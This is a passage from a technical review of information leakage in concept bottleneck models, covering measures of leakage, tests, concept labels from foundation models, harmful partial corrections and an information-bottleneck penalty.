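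Across eight datasets, concepts-task leakage correlated with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced the concept scores, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. It was also well above zero for networks that learn concepts separately and pass on only zeros and ones, though Parisini and colleagues argue that such networks can't leak. Their own measures stayed near zero for these networks. However, concepts-task leakage can miss leaked information when a concept score is often wrong, because the leaked information can make up for the information about the answer lost through those errors.

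*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the scores add about the answer once all the true concepts are known. In the example this is zero, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. The measure therefore misses the leakage that made the correction fail, and detects only information from outside the concept set. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their losses. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers built in less leakage, though a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

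*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) tests for leakage without estimating information. Park shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a truck might get the labels of a rose, and retrains the model. The labels no longer describe the images, so a model that depends on the concepts' meaning should do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, where guessing among the 100 classes gives 1% accuracy, a CBM with yes-or-no concepts scored 1%. The label-free model LF-CBM scored 65%, about the same as with the real labels.

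For the second result, Park turned off the filter that LF-CBM normally uses to discard concepts it can't learn, because it would have removed every concept. The test shows that LF-CBM's final layer can classify images without meaningful concepts, as the experiments with random words also showed. It doesn't show how much a normally trained LF-CBM relies on this.

Park's other test is closer to normal use. On CIFAR-10, revealing the values of 50 of the 143 concepts lowered LF-CBM's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised that of the model with yes-or-no concepts from 86.8% to 89.3%. But the revealed values came from CLIP rather than people, so some were probably wrong.

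### Labels from foundation models

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when models such as CLIP supply the concept labels. They tested LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and the method from *Language in a Bottle* on three datasets that people had also labelled. All three methods used the human annotators' list of concepts, so any difference came from the labelling, not the choice of concepts.

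The models' labels could differ considerably from the human ones. Classifiers often gave the right answer from poor concepts, and their task accuracy was only weakly related to concept quality. Even accurate concepts could have other flaws, such as leaking information.

To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the concepts by how strongly the human labels correlate with the answer. They then predict the answer from only the least relevant concepts, once with the human labels and once with the model's scores. If "young" has little to do with whether a portrait shows a man, its score shouldn't help predict that either. When it does, the score may reflect something else, such as the name of a basketball team on a shirt.

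### Does the bottleneck restrict anything?

Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that leakage follows from the design, because training rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the example, the concept loss penalises the 0.4 because concept 1 is absent, but when λ is small, the gain in predicting the answer can outweigh this penalty.

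*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) disputes the usual conclusion that researchers should eliminate leakage. According to the paper, the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive, and real concept sets are usually incomplete. A model restricted to an incomplete set can't be accurate, so some leakage is often necessary.

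Parisini and colleagues give an example of what each side would give up. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model encodes its estimate of the spread in the score for tumour grade, its recommendations may improve. But a doctor who corrects the grade will also erase that estimate, without knowing it was there.

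The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In the two-concept example, the concepts fully determine the answer, so leakage adds nothing to what accurate scores would provide. The defence of leakage applies when concepts are missing. Hybrid models handle those cases by adding a list of unnamed numbers, called the residual, to the concept scores. The residual is no easier to interpret than an ordinary representation, but the user can see that part of the decision comes from outside the named concepts.

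Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions under which leakage should be benign, meaning that the model stays accurate and people can still correct it. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) restates them for hybrid models. Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the known concepts. Localisation means that the information in each known concept is in that concept's own score and not in the residual.

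Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that replacing a predicted concept with its true value can increase the expected squared error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. If the predicted concept is wrong 1% of the time, for example, the residual lacks only 0.08 bits of the information that sufficiency requires. The increase is unlimited only because the answer can be a number of any size, so the theorem doesn't imply equally large failures in classification. It also leaves open whether exact sufficiency would prevent harm.

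### Correcting only some concepts

These models were attractive from the start partly because people could correct their concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) reported that correcting mistaken concepts substantially improved accuracy. But a person given hundreds of concepts will check only a few, and correcting only some mistakes can do harm even when correcting all of them would help.

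If the final layer subtracts the score for "striped tail" from the score for "striped wing", and both scores are 0.3 too high, the errors cancel. Correcting only the wing score makes the difference 0.3 too low, and correcting the tail score as well makes it right again.

Verghese and colleagues looked for this effect on the CUB bird photographs. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 available, trained hybrid models on each set, and followed 512 random orders of correction. Espinosa Zarlenga's work suggests one remedy, which is to include in the training objective the loss after all the concepts are corrected. Verghese and colleagues' remedy also penalises any single correction that increases the loss.

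| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest increase along the way | Orders with a harmful step | Accuracy before corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards full correction | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Also penalises harmful steps | not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

Without either remedy, correcting all the concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average. The harm was greater when the concept set left more of the answer unexplained. The 91.2% figure counts a correction order as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting value at any point, however slightly, so it makes the problem sound worse than it is. Both remedies also made the concept scores less accurate than ordinary training did.

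Another limitation of standard CBMs is that correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Park's model addresses this by assuming that images fall into hidden groups with typical combinations of concepts. Suppose two groups are equally likely, and a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A black throat initially has a probability of 0.5. Once a person confirms the black crown, the probability of the first group rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

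On CUB, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised this model's accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%. A standard model with yes-or-no concepts improved from 67.3% to 76.8%. These gains are probably larger than a person looking at one photograph could achieve. Park's concept labels are again the same for every bird of a species, so each correction also reveals something about the species.

People make mistakes too. When Park made 20% of the corrections wrong, accuracy averaged over the whole correction process fell from about 99% to 82%. It was 94% when the model checked each correction against the others to allow for errors.

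### Penalising information in the concepts

A penalty in the training loss can limit information when the bottleneck itself doesn't. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use the penalty β · I(X; C), where I(X; C) is the information that the concept scores contain about the input. They tested two versions of the penalty on several kinds of CBM. For a jointly trained CBM, accuracy rose from 70.8% to about 72.7% on CUB, and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, a varied collection of object photographs. Accuracy hardly changed on the animal dataset AwA2.

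The evidence that the penalty reduces leakage is weaker. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score and a related score, both of which Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. Galliamov and colleagues' own results illustrate this. On CUB, the jointly trained CBM had an impurity of 4.69 without the penalty and about 2.0 with it, but a CBM with separately trained yes-or-no concepts scored 3.77, even though it should hardly leak at all.

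It is also unclear whether compression causes the improvement. Some ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues reply that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 changed accuracy on CUB by at most half a percentage point, so part of the gain may come from something else, such as the random noise their method adds to the scores. The penalty also doesn't distinguish leaked information from information about the concept, which a good score must contain.

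Galliamov and colleagues support the method with a PAC-Bayes bound. Such bounds limit the error on new data to the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the learned distribution of weights and one fixed before training. They show that the penalised model's error is below the ordinary model's bound by a margin that is positive only if

β < 1 / (2√(2NA))

where N is the number of training images and A is this distance plus log(2√N/δ). CUB has about 4,800 training images. For 95% confidence, β would have to be below 0.002 even if the distance were zero, while the main experiments use 0.5.

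The comparison also uses a bound on the ordinary model's error, which could be much higher than its actual error. The proof replaces I(X; C) with an upper limit based on the network's weights, so it applies to a model with a different penalty from the one used in training. Even a valid bound would only limit prediction error on new data, which can be low when a score labelled "tumour grade" actually records whether the cancer has spread.
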